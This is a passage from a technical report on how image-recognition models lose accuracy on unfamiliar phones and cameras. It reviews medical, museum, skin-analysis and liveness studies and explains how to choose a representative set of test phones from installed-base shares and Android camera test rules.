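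With nine makers, guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. Every caption-trained encoder scored above 20 per cent and some scored above 30, a level that no encoder trained on images alone reached. These scores are low for camera identification, but the classifier had only a thin border of each photo to work from. Ramos and colleagues also found detectable traces of exposure and other settings, and found them again in ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures re-photographed at various camera settings. The evidence on distinguishing phone models is more limited, because all 12 models in that test were iPhones.

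The traces also affect which pictures an encoder places close together. With whole FlickrExif photos and one version of CLIP, on average 70 per cent of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera as the picture itself, phone or non-phone. For one large encoder trained on labelled pictures, the figure was 53 per cent. Because the photos were not masked, some of CLIP's 70 per cent may reflect what people photograph with their phones rather than the traces.

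PairCams, the group's other collection, removes that doubt, and it shows real objects and scenes instead of a screen. It has 730 pairs of photos, each showing the same thing from the same angle, with one photo taken on a smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. Ramos and colleagues gave an encoder one photo of a pair and had it find the other among distractors. If the query was a phone photo of a chair, the right answer was the older camera's photo of the same chair. The distractors also came from older cameras in one setting, and were phone photos like the query in the other.

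Every encoder did worse when the distractors shared the query's type of camera, and the caption-trained encoders lost the most accuracy. One that was almost perfect in the easier setting fell below 85 per cent in the harder one, so for more than 15 queries in 100 its top match was a picture of something else from the same type of camera. However, PairCams compares modern phones with digital cameras from 2014 or earlier. Two current phones are presumably more alike, but PairCams doesn't measure by how much.

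In another experiment, Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours while controlling the JPEG settings. When all the training pictures had one setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with matching settings. Accuracy changed far more when the setting was correlated with the label. In the harmful case, the test picture shared its setting with the training pictures of every wrong class but not with those of the right class, so the JPEG traces biased the classification towards the wrong classes.

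The same could happen with phones. Suppose that most of a bird app's sparrow photos came from one phone and most of its finch photos from another. The encoder would then represent a sparrow photographed with the second phone as slightly more like a finch. Kim and colleagues prevented this by photographing every class with every phone. A model trained on a dataset assembled without that control could lose more accuracy on a new phone than the laboratory figures suggest.

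Ramos and colleagues suspect that the caption-trained encoders keep more information about the camera because their training uses little *augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images so that the model learns to ignore such changes. When they trained one with strong colour augmentation, it kept weaker traces of the camera. They don't claim that this is the whole cause, and some SigLIP encoders keep less information about JPEG settings without such training.

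Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, often begin with a CLIP- or SigLIP-type encoder, so the traces could affect their answers too. Whether they do is an open question, and a brief search found no 2026 repeat of these phone comparisons with current vision-language models. Robustness tests for such models tend to use synthetic damage, which is much cheaper than a rack of phones. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on vision-language reasoning, adds random noise, re-encodes pictures as JPEGs of quality 10, 30 or 70, greys out patches and pastes small icons into the corners. None of these alters the white balance or the tone curve, the two stages whose removal reduced accuracy the most in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

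## Which applications lose accuracy on unfamiliar devices

Photographing purses and Chihuahuas on a monitor isolates the effect of the phone, but a team can learn little from it about its own product. Other researchers have tested models on practical tasks, such as screening for cancer, reading X-rays, grading skin and locating a visitor in a museum. Most of these studies are weaker experiments because each device usually photographed different people, in different places and with different staff, and any of those differences can lower a score as easily as the camera can.

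Many of the studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. If a model gives each picture a score $s$ for disease, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased picture outscores a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{diseased}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{diseased}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

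AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank diseased patients above healthy ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it can miss a device shift that changes every score by the same amount. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and on phone A a diseased patient scores 0.6 and a healthy one 0.4. If phone B adds 0.2 to every score, AUROC stays at 1 because the ranking is the same, but the healthy patient now scores 0.6 and gets a false alarm.

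### Cervical screening on a new phone

In places with few laboratories, health workers often check for cervical precancer by applying acetic acid to the cervix and looking for changes, but even experts do this with only moderate accuracy. In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) tested a model meant to help by sorting photographs into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. Its developers had built it with 17,013 images of 9,462 women, taken with cerviscopes (cameras made for this examination) and digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) cameras. The researchers then ran it on 1,669 images of 580 women from Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand, all taken with one phone model, the Samsung Galaxy J8.

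| Training images | Test images | AUROC, normal against the rest | AUROC, precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerviscope and DSLR | Cerviscope and DSLR | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Cerviscope and DSLR | Galaxy J8, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cerviscope, DSLR, and Galaxy J8 from five countries | Galaxy J8, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Without retraining, the model labelled no J8 images normal, so as a screening test on that phone it would have cleared nobody. Its scores were still fairly consistent between repeat photos of the same woman. On a severity scale from 0 to 2, the 95 per cent limits of agreement were 0.24 on the familiar devices and 0.36 on the J8. A team that checked only whether scores were consistent on a new phone could have missed the failure.

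Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the device affected the model more than geography did. Their evidence includes the Bolivian result in the table, for which the model had trained on J8 images but none from Bolivia. They also projected the model's internal features onto a two-dimensional map. The J8 images formed their own cluster, away from those taken with the training devices, while images from the six countries overlapped within it.

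The conclusion is plausible, but neither piece of evidence separates the effect of the phone from other differences. Every J8 image came from the new collection and no training image came from a J8, so the separate cluster could reflect anything the new images had in common, including the way staff took them. Nobody tested a familiar camera in a new country, or a J8 at one of the original sites. The Bolivian test covered 88 women, only 15 of whom had precancer or cancer. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the original model's score on Bolivia alone, so part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.79 may have occurred because the Bolivian cases were easier than the pooled ones.

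Patient selection is a bigger problem. In Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand, the clinics photographed women who had already tested positive on visual inspection. Cameroon and Thailand supplied 328 of the 598 normal images, so more than half of the normal images show a cervix that had looked abnormal to a health worker. Such images are hard to tell from disease with any camera. Brazil's images all came from women with confirmed disease and make up 410 of the 606 images of precancer or cancer. Kenya supplied two thirds of the indeterminate images and no normal ones. Diagnosis is therefore correlated with country, and any peculiarity of the Brazilian photographs, such as their lighting, would raise or lower the precancer score.

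Labelling could also have contributed. When a biopsy was missing or showed nothing serious, a local clinician and an expert from the US National Cancer Institute chose between "normal" and "indeterminate", site by site. That could make the figure for separating normal from the rest less reliable. But labelling is a poor explanation for the fall from 0.82 to 0.60 on precancer, because precancer labels are based mainly on biopsies.

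The J8 figures are a reasonable estimate of how the model would have performed if released to those clinics, but they don't separate the effect of the J8's camera from that of the clinics. Adding some J8 images to the training data improved performance on J8 test images. However, the added images came from the same clinics as the test images, so the improvement could have come from adapting to the camera or to the clinics.

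### Keeping the place the same

A study of chest X-rays comes closer to separating the effect of the device from that of the site. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, used images from two Spanish hospitals that owned the same model of Fujifilm X-ray machine. They took a network with general pretraining, trained it on 300 Fujifilm images from one hospital to distinguish COVID-19 patients from people with clear chests, and tested it on sets of 94 images, half of them COVID-19 cases.

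| Test images | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 9.8 points |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 18.9 points |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 33.5 points |

The model lost nearly ten points at another hospital, even on the same type of machine. Within the second hospital, it lost a further 9.1 points on the Carestream machine and a further 23.7 on the General Electric one, where it did no better than chance. Fujifilm and Carestream machines convert X-ray exposure into pixel values along a logarithmic curve, while the General Electric machine uses a linear one. This resembles a difference in tone mapping between phones, and leaving out tone mapping caused one of the two largest losses in Kim and colleagues' software experiments. The test sets are small and each machine X-rayed different patients, so the exact size of each loss is uncertain.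 But the study supports both sides of the argument over the cervical result, that the site matters and that the device can matter more.

The closest equivalent with phones is a test in a natural history museum in Porto. Mamede, Silva and colleagues (2025) wanted an app to recognise which of 21 areas a visitor was standing in (*Machine Learning Models for Indoor Positioning Using Bluetooth RSSI and Video Data*). They filmed each area for about two minutes with a Google Pixel 4 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9T, when the museum had no visitors and the lighting in each room was constant. For the image model, they used MobileNetV1 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer.

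| Training phone | Accuracy on Pixel frames | Accuracy on Redmi frames |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 4 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Redmi 9T | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The Pixel-trained model's error rate rose from 8 to 27 per cent. Pretraining on ImageNet's varied web pictures did not prevent this, although the comparison of the laboratory experiments suggested that such pretraining helps. Mamede and colleagues measured the frames and found that those from the Pixel had longer exposures, less noise and more sharpness. They point out that the Pixel has optical stabilisation and the Redmi doesn't, which would matter to someone walking through dim rooms with a phone.

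The 19-point gap probably overstates the camera's effect. The researchers took one frame per second from each video and put 80 per cent of the frames in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set. Two frames a second apart can look almost the same, so a model can score well on test frames from the same phone by recognising the recording. Frames from the other phone come from a different recording as well as a different camera.

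Another of their tests suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the recording. They trained several networks on frames from both phones and tested them on new walks through the museum. Accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.91 on held-out frames from the original recordings, 0.72 to 0.79 on the new Redmi walk and 0.62 to 0.68 on the new Pixel walk. A new recording on a familiar phone lowered accuracy by about 12 points with the Redmi and about 22 with the Pixel, compared with 19 for changing the phone. The new walks also followed a freer path, and during the Pixel walk someone had left a door open, so objects from the next room appeared in the frames and caused errors.

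### One change of camera, twelve diseases

Retinal photography differs greatly from phone photography, but it allows a useful comparison because one change of camera can affect many diagnoses. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used a Brazilian collection covering 8,524 patients at three eye clinics in São Paulo. The clinics took about 65 per cent of the pictures with a Canon CR-2 and the rest with a Nikon NF5050. Tang converted the pictures to feature vectors with RETFound-Green, an encoder pretrained on 75,000 retinal photographs, without training it further. She then trained small classifiers on the Canon vectors for 12 tasks and tested them on Canon and Nikon pictures of unseen patients. For each task, this table uses the classifier and image size that performed best on the Canon validation pictures.

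| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, present or absent | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Stage of diabetic retinopathy | 0.692 | 0.527 |

The scores are AUROCs, except for the staging task, which uses quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa measures agreement on ordered grades and penalizes larger errors more, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

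The same change of camera severely reduced accuracy for some diagnoses but not for others. Using a pretrained encoder, even one built for this kind of image, did not consistently prevent the loss. A team whose product returns several results would have to check each one.

The loss of accuracy is better established for hypertensive retinopathy than for haemorrhage. Tang tested five types of classifier at four image sizes on every task, and the score for hypertensive retinopathy fell by 0.10 to 0.28 in all 20 combinations. For haemorrhage, the confidence intervals given in the table for the two cameras overlap (0.670 to 0.891 for Canon, 0.451 to 0.716 for Nikon). With a random forest, the haemorrhage score fell only from 0.785 to 0.749 on the smallest images, and on the largest it was slightly higher for Nikon pictures than for Canon ones.

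For staging, the better classifier depended on the camera. The classifier in the table fell from 0.692 on Canon pictures to 0.527 on Nikon ones, while a support vector machine, another standard type, rose from 0.662 to 0.716. Most teams would choose a classifier by its score on the original camera, the Canon, which here would have meant choosing the worse one for the Nikon.

The cameras also photographed different patients, and the pictures differed in quality. Specialists judged 18.6 per cent of the Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8 per cent of the Canon images. Nearly all of this difference came from framing, which was inadequate in 15.8 per cent of Nikon images and 4.8 per cent of Canon ones. Focus was slightly better on the Nikon. Framing depends on the operator and the patient as well as the camera. Tang says the data don't allow her to separate the effect of the camera from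 that of picture quality, and she leaves a test with quality control to future work.

### Whether standardised acquisition helps

If models lose accuracy on unfamiliar devices because those devices make pictures differently, the loss should be smaller where makers follow a common standard. Comparing two types of medical scanner gives a rough test. Computed tomography (CT) values follow a shared scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the contrast between tissues depends on timing and angle settings that vary between scanners and hospitals.

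Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks on seven public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images. They split each dataset by scanner maker, trained on one group and tested on both, and repeated this ten times. On the unfamiliar group, AUROC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that CT had the smallest drop because it is more standardised.

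The averages fit that explanation, but they rest on very few comparisons. The MRI average comes from four, and most of the average loss comes from a prostate model trained on Siemens scans. Its score fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makers' scans, which is no better than guessing. The other three changes were −0.072, −0.035 and +0.005. Without the Siemens result, the MRI average is −0.034, close to CT's −0.022. The X-ray figure comes from one dataset, where the loss was 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other.

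The patients also differed between scanners, and the tasks differed between scan types. Detecting a tumour in a slice of prostate and judging whether a lung nodule looks malignant are not equally hard, so the MRI and CT figures aren't directly comparable. Guo and colleagues present standardisation as a hypothesis. The results are consistent with it, but they are only weak evidence that standardising how users take pictures would solve the problem.

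Guo and colleagues rescaled every image to a standard average brightness and spread before training, but the prostate model's accuracy still collapsed. Matching overall brightness and contrast between devices therefore isn't always enough, and that finding does carry over to phones.

### Skin lesions on several phones

For skin-lesion software, researchers have photographed the same lesions with several devices, which the previous studies did not do. The usual setup also standardises part of the capture by placing a dermoscope, a magnifying attachment that typically has its own light, between the phone and the skin.

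An early comparison of devices, a 2019 study by Phillips and colleagues, tested DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, lists the study's AUROC for melanoma as 0.879 with an iPhone, 0.823 with a Samsung Galaxy and 0.850 with a DSLR, supposedly the best camera. The DSLR figure covers 271 lesions and the iPhone figure 389, so part of the gap may come from which lesions each device photographed. A published correction, *Error in Key Points* (2019), gives the iPhone's AUROC as 0.958. The two iPhone figures presumably describe different sets of lesions, so the review's numbers are more useful for comparing devices than for judging the software's accuracy.

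A later study of DERM, *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023), had images that were better paired across phones. It recruited 572 patients at four UK hospital trusts and photographed 611 suspicious lesions with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10, all fitted with the same model of dermoscope. Nearly 97 per cent of the analysed lesions had usable pictures from all three phones. Skin Analytics employed several of the researchers.

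The software's AUROC was similar across the phones. On lesions with a biopsy, it was about 0.90 for basal cell carcinoma with either iPhone and 0.87 with the Samsung, and about 0.89 and 0.85 for squamous cell carcinoma. Marsden and colleagues take this as a sign that the software generalises well across cameras. But the software gave a lesion the same final label on both iPhones only 72.9 per cent of the time. Labels from the Samsung matched those from the iPhone 6S in 60.3 per cent of cases and those from the iPhone 11 in 61.7 per cent.

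| Result with preset thresholds | iPhone 6S | iPhone 11 | Galaxy S10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged as cancer | 95.7% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| Non-cancers cleared of cancer | 41.6% | 45.0% | 54.5% |
| Atypical moles flagged as atypical or worse | 86.4% | 59.1% | 38.1% |

The software detected nearly every cancer with all three phones, but for every 100 lesions that weren't cancer, it would have raised a false alarm for about 58 with the iPhone 6S and 46 with the Samsung. The gap was widest for atypical moles. Although there were only 21 or 22 of them, the confidence intervals for the iPhone 6S (64.0 to 96.4 per cent) and the Samsung (19.0 to 61.3 per cent) do not overlap.

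Marsden and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement could come from lesions that score near a threshold, where a small change in score changes the label. They propose setting the thresholds separately for each phone. Their results don't include the agreement between two photos from the same phone. Cidon and colleagues found that repeated shots alone can change a classifier's answer, so the cameras are not responsible for all of the 27 to 40 per cent of labels that differed.

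Another skin-cancer study found no clear gap between Android phones and iPhones. Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues (2023), in *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*, tested two networks on 1,171 lesions from 238 patients in Graz. A dermatologist photographed the lesions from about 15 centimetres with a Samsung S7, an Honor 7A, a Huawei P10, an iPhone XS or an iPhone 6s, using the phone's own camera and flash. One network chose the right subcategory for 81.2 per cent of lesions on Android and 84.8 per cent on iPhones, and the other for 88.2 and 89.0 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

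Kränke and colleagues say the training photographs came from a variety of mobile devices and untrained users, and credit this variety for the networks' robustness. The explanation is sensible, but the comparison is too coarse to test it. It combines three quite different Android phones into one average, which could hide a poor result on the cheapest. Only about 15 per cent of the scans came from iPhones, and by a rough calculation, the first network's result is compatible with a true gap of nine points in the iPhones' favour.

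### Grading a face from a selfie

Cosmetic skin analysis requires finer judgements than deciding whether skin is cancerous. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) photographed 1,099 people in Korea in a booth with a Nikon DSLR and flash. The participants were also photographed with a Samsung tablet and took selfies with their own phones. Five dermatologists graded eight signs, such as forehead wrinkles, cheek pores and pigmentation, on scales from 0 to a maximum of 4, 5 or 6.

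Lee and colleagues then ran the DSLR-trained models on the tablet and phone pictures. They describe performance on these pictures as high, with a noticeable decline for pigmentation. The published results for the DSLR-trained models also include the share of people at each grade. This allows a harsher test, which is to compare the models' accuracy on each sign with that of a program that gives everybody the same grade. The figures below are averages over the eight signs.

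| Pictures | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| DSLR | 51% | 93% |
| Tablet | 43% | 84% |
| Participants' own phones | 41% | 81% |
| *No picture: the best single grade for everyone* | *45%* | *82%* |

On people's own phones, the models did no better by either measure than a program that gives every picture the same answer. They may still have ranked faces usefully, which a constant answer can't do. But "within one grade" is a very forgiving measure when most people have middling skin. For cheek pores, answering "2" every time would be within one grade for 91 per cent of faces, while the model managed 89 per cent on phone pictures. On phones, the models were least accurate for crow's feet, with 63 per cent within one grade.

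The same people appear in all the pictures, so these losses don't come from differences between patients. The booth had a flash and a fixed camera, and the selfies had neither, so lighting could explain at least part of them. The study therefore measures the whole change from studio to selfie, not the effect of the camera alone. Users of a product built on studio pictures would make the same change.

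### Face liveness and identity checks

Face liveness detection software distinguishes a live person in front of the camera from a printed photo or a screen. Print dots, moiré patterns and slightly wrong skin colours can all reveal a fake, but a phone's noise reduction, sharpening and white balance alter these signs. A detector could therefore classify a live person as a fake because of an unfamiliar phone's processing, or miss a fake because the processing has removed the signs.

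Researchers in this field test for the problem directly, using datasets such as OULU-NPU, a public collection of face videos from the front cameras of six phones. Its leave-one-camera-out protocol trains a model on five of the phones and tests it on the sixth. The relevant figure is the result on the worst phone, not the average over all six.

Remote identity checks combine a liveness test, a photograph of an identity document, and a comparison of the person's face with the one on the document. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested such systems. To show whether accuracy varies by phone, a test would have to report results for each phone separately, preferably using the same volunteers and documents. An overall pass rate wouldn't be enough, even from a large test. The expectation that liveness and identity checks lose accuracy on new phones is inferred from how they work, and a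 team would need per-phone results for its own system to estimate the size of the loss.

### Warning signs in a planned product

A team can compare its task with these cases before collecting any data. Some of the warning signs below are based on measured comparisons, and others mostly on reasoning.

| Warning sign | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on colour or brightness | Reading the line on a lateral flow test | Controlled comparison, mostly in software |
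| The answer depends on fine texture | Grading wrinkles | Comparison, but other conditions changed too |
| The signal is small or faint | Finding a bleed in the retina | Inference, with mixed results |
| The output is a number or depends on a fixed threshold | Estimating how cloudy water is | Comparison for thresholds, inference for measurements |
| Users frame and light the picture themselves | Selfies for skin analysis | Mostly inference |

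The evidence is strongest for *colour and brightness*, and comes from Kim and colleagues' software experiments. The results from X-ray machines with different response curves are consistent with this. How much a given product is affected depends on whether its model needs colour. A warm colour cast can mislead a model that judges a rash by its redness, but needn't affect one that separates chairs from tables.

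The evidence on *fine texture* comes from the museum study and the skin study, which used selfies. In the museum study, sharpness and noise differed measurably between the Pixel and the Redmi. In the skin study, models trained on DSLR photos struggled with wrinkles in phone pictures. Neither result shows how much texture alone contributed, because the recording also changed with the phone in the museum study, and the lighting also changed in the skin study.

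The size of the feature a model must detect is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it will lose accuracy on unfamiliar devices. In the retinal results, accuracy on haemorrhage fell a lot with some classifiers and little with others. Detection of diabetic retinopathy, which also often appears as tiny spots, didn't suffer at all. A small target is still a reason to test early, because noise reduction can erase a faint spot while leaving a large object untouched.

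*Numbers and thresholds* are risky because a small change in the image can change the result. If a phone makes everything 10 per cent darker, a mug still looks like a mug, but a model that converts darkness into a concentration may now be 10 per cent out. Marsden and colleagues' results support the claim about thresholds, since their phones had similar AUROCs but produced different labels for more than a quarter of the lesions. The claim about measurements is an inference from the arithmetic.

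The evidence that free-form capture is a risk is fairly weak. In the skin-grading study, the tablet's on-screen grid helped participants line up their faces, and tablet pictures did slightly better than selfies (84 against 81 per cent within one grade). But the study used one tablet and many phones, so the grid may not explain the difference. Kränke and colleagues found no significant gap with hand-held phones and no attachment, while Marsden and colleagues found frequent disagreement even though every phone had a dermoscope attached. Controlling how users take a picture removes some variation, but not the variation introduced afterwards by the phone's processing.

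## Choosing the phones the model must work on

No team can test a model on every phone that people own. Kim and colleagues report that more than ten thousand types of device are on the market, citing papers from 2019 and 2020, and that over 500 new smartphones come out each year, citing a 2022 source. These counts are too old to plan with, but they show the rough scale of the problem.

The number of models matters less than how users spread across them. The *installed base* is the set of devices that the intended users own now, with the share of each. If $w_{(1)}$ is the share of the most common model, $w_{(2)}$ that of the next and so on, then the $n$ most common models cover a share of

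$$C(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{(i)}$$

A team should calculate $C(10)$ and $C(100)$ separately for each country where it plans to release. If ten phone models account for 70 per cent of users, testing those ten shows what most users will experience. If they account for only 15 per cent, most users have phones the team will not test, so the tested phones have to represent the rest.

### Finding out which phones people own

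The best source for choosing the phones is usually the usage log of an app that the model's intended users already have. The log should record the maker's model code as well as the phone's name, because one name can cover phones with different image signal processors (ISPs). Cidon and colleagues, for example, list their Galaxy S10 as an SM-G973U1.

A log of active users leaves out everyone who stopped using the app. If an earlier version worked badly on cheap phones, their owners may have deleted it, so the log would contain few of those phones. The team would then test few of them and could miss the same fault again. Counting first launches instead of active users reduces this bias.

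The phones used in a pilot may also differ from those the public owns, because the volunteers may be staff or enthusiasts with newer phones. A pilot that lends out phones gives no information about what people own.

Sales figures favour new phones. If $s_{m,t}$ is the number of phones of model $m$ sold in year $t$, and $r(a)$ is the fraction still in use after $a$ years, the number in use in year $T$ is

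$$N_m = \sum_{t \le T} s_{m,t}\; r(T-t)$$

Suppose a maker sold a million of an old model three years ago and 400,000 of its successor this year. If 60 per cent of the old phones are still in use, they outnumber the new ones by 600,000 to 400,000, yet this year's sales figures don't include them. Second-hand phones make sales figures an even less reliable guide to which phones are in use, because they may end up in a different country from the one that recorded the sale.

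Market-share services often publish shares by maker, so a team has to guess how each maker's share divides among its models. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they set the proportions of their nine phones. They combined makers' shares from StatCounter, a web analytics company, with a separate estimate of how many phones fall into each performance tier. Their nine percentages match, to within rounding, the products of the makers' shares (77 per cent Samsung, 15 per cent LG and 8 per cent Google) and the tiers' shares (15 per cent high-end, 35 per cent mid-range and 50 per cent low-end). The Galaxy S6's 38 per cent is therefore the share of all low-end Samsungs (77 × 0.50 = 38.5), not the share of people who owned an S6. The multiplication assumes that every maker's phones divide among the tiers in the same way, which would be badly wrong for a maker that sells mostly cheap phones.

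A survey can reach people who have never installed the app. Many won't know their exact phone model, so asking for a screenshot of the phone's "About" page is more reliable than asking for the model name.

### Grouping phones by what changes the picture

When the test phones have to stand in for others, the team needs groups of phones that are likely to produce similar pictures.

| Feature | Effect on the picture | How a team can find out |
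|---|---|---|
| Main sensor | Noise, detail and raw colour | Specification sheets, which may omit it |
| Chip maker | ISP hardware | Specification sheets |
| Phone maker's software | White balance, tone, sharpening, retouching | Taking pictures |
| Price tier and release year | Rough stand-ins for sensor, lens and burst processing | Catalogues |
| Front or rear camera | A different lens and sensor, and often different treatment of faces | The product's design |

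Grouping phones by every feature at once produces too many groups. Five makers, three price tiers, three age bands and two cameras give 90 combinations, before counting sensors and chips. If the product uses only the rear camera, there are 45, and the team can merge small groups that it expects to behave alike.

Brand predicted accuracy loss poorly in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so brand alone is a poor basis for merging phones. Averaging the loss from training on one phone and testing on another with the loss in the reverse direction gives a rough distance between the two. By that measure, the Galaxy S22 was about 20 per cent from the LG Velvet but 36 per cent from the Galaxy S9 and 40 per cent from the S6. The Velvet was closer to the Galaxy S9 (7 per cent) than to LG's own G7 (14 per cent). The two Pixels, however, were the closest pair, at about 3 per cent.

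Price and age are hard to separate in that experiment because the three "low-end" phones were also the three oldest. An old flagship and a new budget phone may cost the same second-hand, but the flagship may have a better lens and the budget phone may have newer software. They should go in different groups unless test photographs show they behave alike.

### What Android's camera rules guarantee

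Android phones come from many makers, so Google sets some common requirements for their cameras. An app can look up a camera's *hardware level*, which indicates how much control the app has over the camera. The table combines descriptions from the Android Open Source Project and Android Developers.

| Hardware level | What an app can rely on |
|---|---|
| LEGACY | A compatibility mode with minimal support and no control of individual frames |
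| LIMITED | Some of the newer controls, with most of them optional |
| FULL | Manual control of the sensor and of later processing; raw capture still optional |
| LEVEL_3 | Raw capture and reprocessing of saved frames as well |
| EXTERNAL | Roughly LIMITED, for removable cameras such as USB webcams |

Android's camera hardware level describes how much control an app has over the camera, not how the picture looks, so two FULL phones can render the same leaf in different greens. The level is still worth recording in the usage log because some phones don't let an app set the exposure or white balance itself. If the product relies on that control, the test set should include one of those phones. An app can also declare that it needs a FULL phone, which lets Google Play hide it from owners of other phones.

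Android's other safeguard is the Camera Image Test Suite (ITS), in which a phone photographs charts and other targets, many of them under controlled light. The Android Open Source Project's *Camera ITS overview* requires a phone to pass the tests for the features it advertises to third-party apps. If a phone doesn't advertise raw capture, for instance, it skips the tests of raw files, and the skip counts as a pass.

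The Android Open Source Project's *Camera ITS tests* describes the test suite as functional and not a measure of image quality. Phones from different makers can meet the limits discussed here without producing the same picture. Several limits compare a phone only with itself. For example, when a zooming phone switches from its ultrawide lens to its wide one, the brightness of a grey patch must change by less than 4 per cent and its colour ratios by less than 3 per cent. Fixed limits can also be loose. In one flash test, the picture's average brightness can be anywhere between 68 and 102, so one phone can pass with a picture nearly 50 per cent brighter than another's. The night-mode test sets a minimum brightness for its grey squares but no maximum.

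Some ITS limits also depend on what people can see. Android 17 reduced the permitted difference between a phone's JPEG and uncompressed pictures to catch hue differences that users would notice, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android 17 Camera Image Test Suite release notes*. Much smaller differences can change a classifier's answer. MobileNetV2, for example, gave different answers for two photos of a water bottle that looked the same. Passing ITS shows app developers that a camera's functions work as advertised, but it is weak evidence that a model will classify the camera's pictures correctly.

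### The phone's camera app and everyone else's

A phone's own camera app can use processing that other apps can't request. Android's public camera interface has two operating modes, normal and high-speed. Since Android 8.0, a separate system call has let phone makers' camera apps turn on their own custom modes. The extensions introduced in Android 17 may give other apps some of this processing, and an app can check which extensions a phone has, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026).

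A recent ITS test measures the resulting gap by photographing a chart with the phone's own camera app and with the Jetpack Camera App, which imitates how social media apps take pictures. The two pictures may differ by up to 10 in brightness, 4 in white balance and 6 in colour rendering, each on the test's own scale. Android 17 made the brightness and white balance limits mandatory, along with a check that both apps capture the same field of view, but left the colour rendering limit optional for now.

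Phones that launched with Android 15 or earlier are exempt from this test, even after an upgrade to Android 17. In late 2026 they presumably make up most of the Android phones in use. On those phones, there is no official limit on how much the pictures taken in a team's own app can differ from the ones in the user's gallery.

The test photographs should therefore come from the product's own capture screen. If users can also upload pictures from their gallery, the team needs photographs from each phone's camera app too, so 12 phones means 24 combinations to test.

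### Three ways to pick the test phones

The simplest approach is to test the most common phone models, but this gives a firm estimate of accuracy only for the people who own them. If the 12 most common models belong to only 35 per cent of users, accuracy across all users could lie anywhere in a range 65 percentage points wide, because accuracy for the untested users could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

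Choosing phones *for spread* means taking at least one from every group, including the rare ones. This is the best way to look for failures, because it deliberately covers old sensors, unusual chips and cheap lenses. A plain average over such a set has little meaning, since a phone that represents 2 per cent of users counts as much as one that represents 20. The team can weight each group by its share of users, $W_g$:

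$$\hat{A} = \sum_g W_g\,\bar{A}_g$$

where $\bar{A}_g$ is the average accuracy on the phones tested from group $g$. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that those phones are typical of their group.

*Random selection* requires no assumption about which phones are alike. The team draws users at random from the installed base and tests the phone model each one owns, so a phone with a 10 per cent share has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen in each draw. The expected average accuracy across the draws equals the accuracy for all users. With only a dozen draws, though, the average will be imprecise, and the sample can easily miss a small group.

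A team can combine the last two approaches by forming groups of phones, then drawing at random from each group. This guarantees that old and cheap phones are included and prevents the team from choosing a budget phone just because it is on hand.

### Twelve phones for two countries

Suppose an app that identifies garden plants with the rear camera is about to launch in two countries. The team expects 60 per cent of the photographs to come from country A, where iPhones are common, and 40 per cent from country B, where cheap Android phones are common. The numbers in this example are invented, and "recent" means released in the past three years.

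| Group | Country A | Country B | All photographs | Guessed spread | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent iPhone | 30% | 5% | 20.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Older iPhone | 20% | 5% | 14.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Recent high-end Android | 15% | 5% | 11.0% | 3 | 1 |
| Recent mid-range Android, chip maker X | 12% | 20% | 15.2% | 4 | 2 |
| Recent mid-range Android, chip maker Y | 8% | 20% | 12.8% | 4 | 2 |
| Recent cheap Android | 5% | 25% | 13.0% | 7 | 3 |
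| Older high-end or mid-range Android | 7% | 10% | 8.2% | 4 | 1 |
| Older cheap Android | 3% | 10% | 5.8% | 6 | 1 |

The combined share for recent iPhones is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 per cent, and the other rows use the same formula. Dividing the 12 phones strictly by share would give the iPhone groups about four, but testing a second or third recent cheap Android should reveal more than testing another iPhone, because those Androids come from many makers while one company designs every iPhone's processing.

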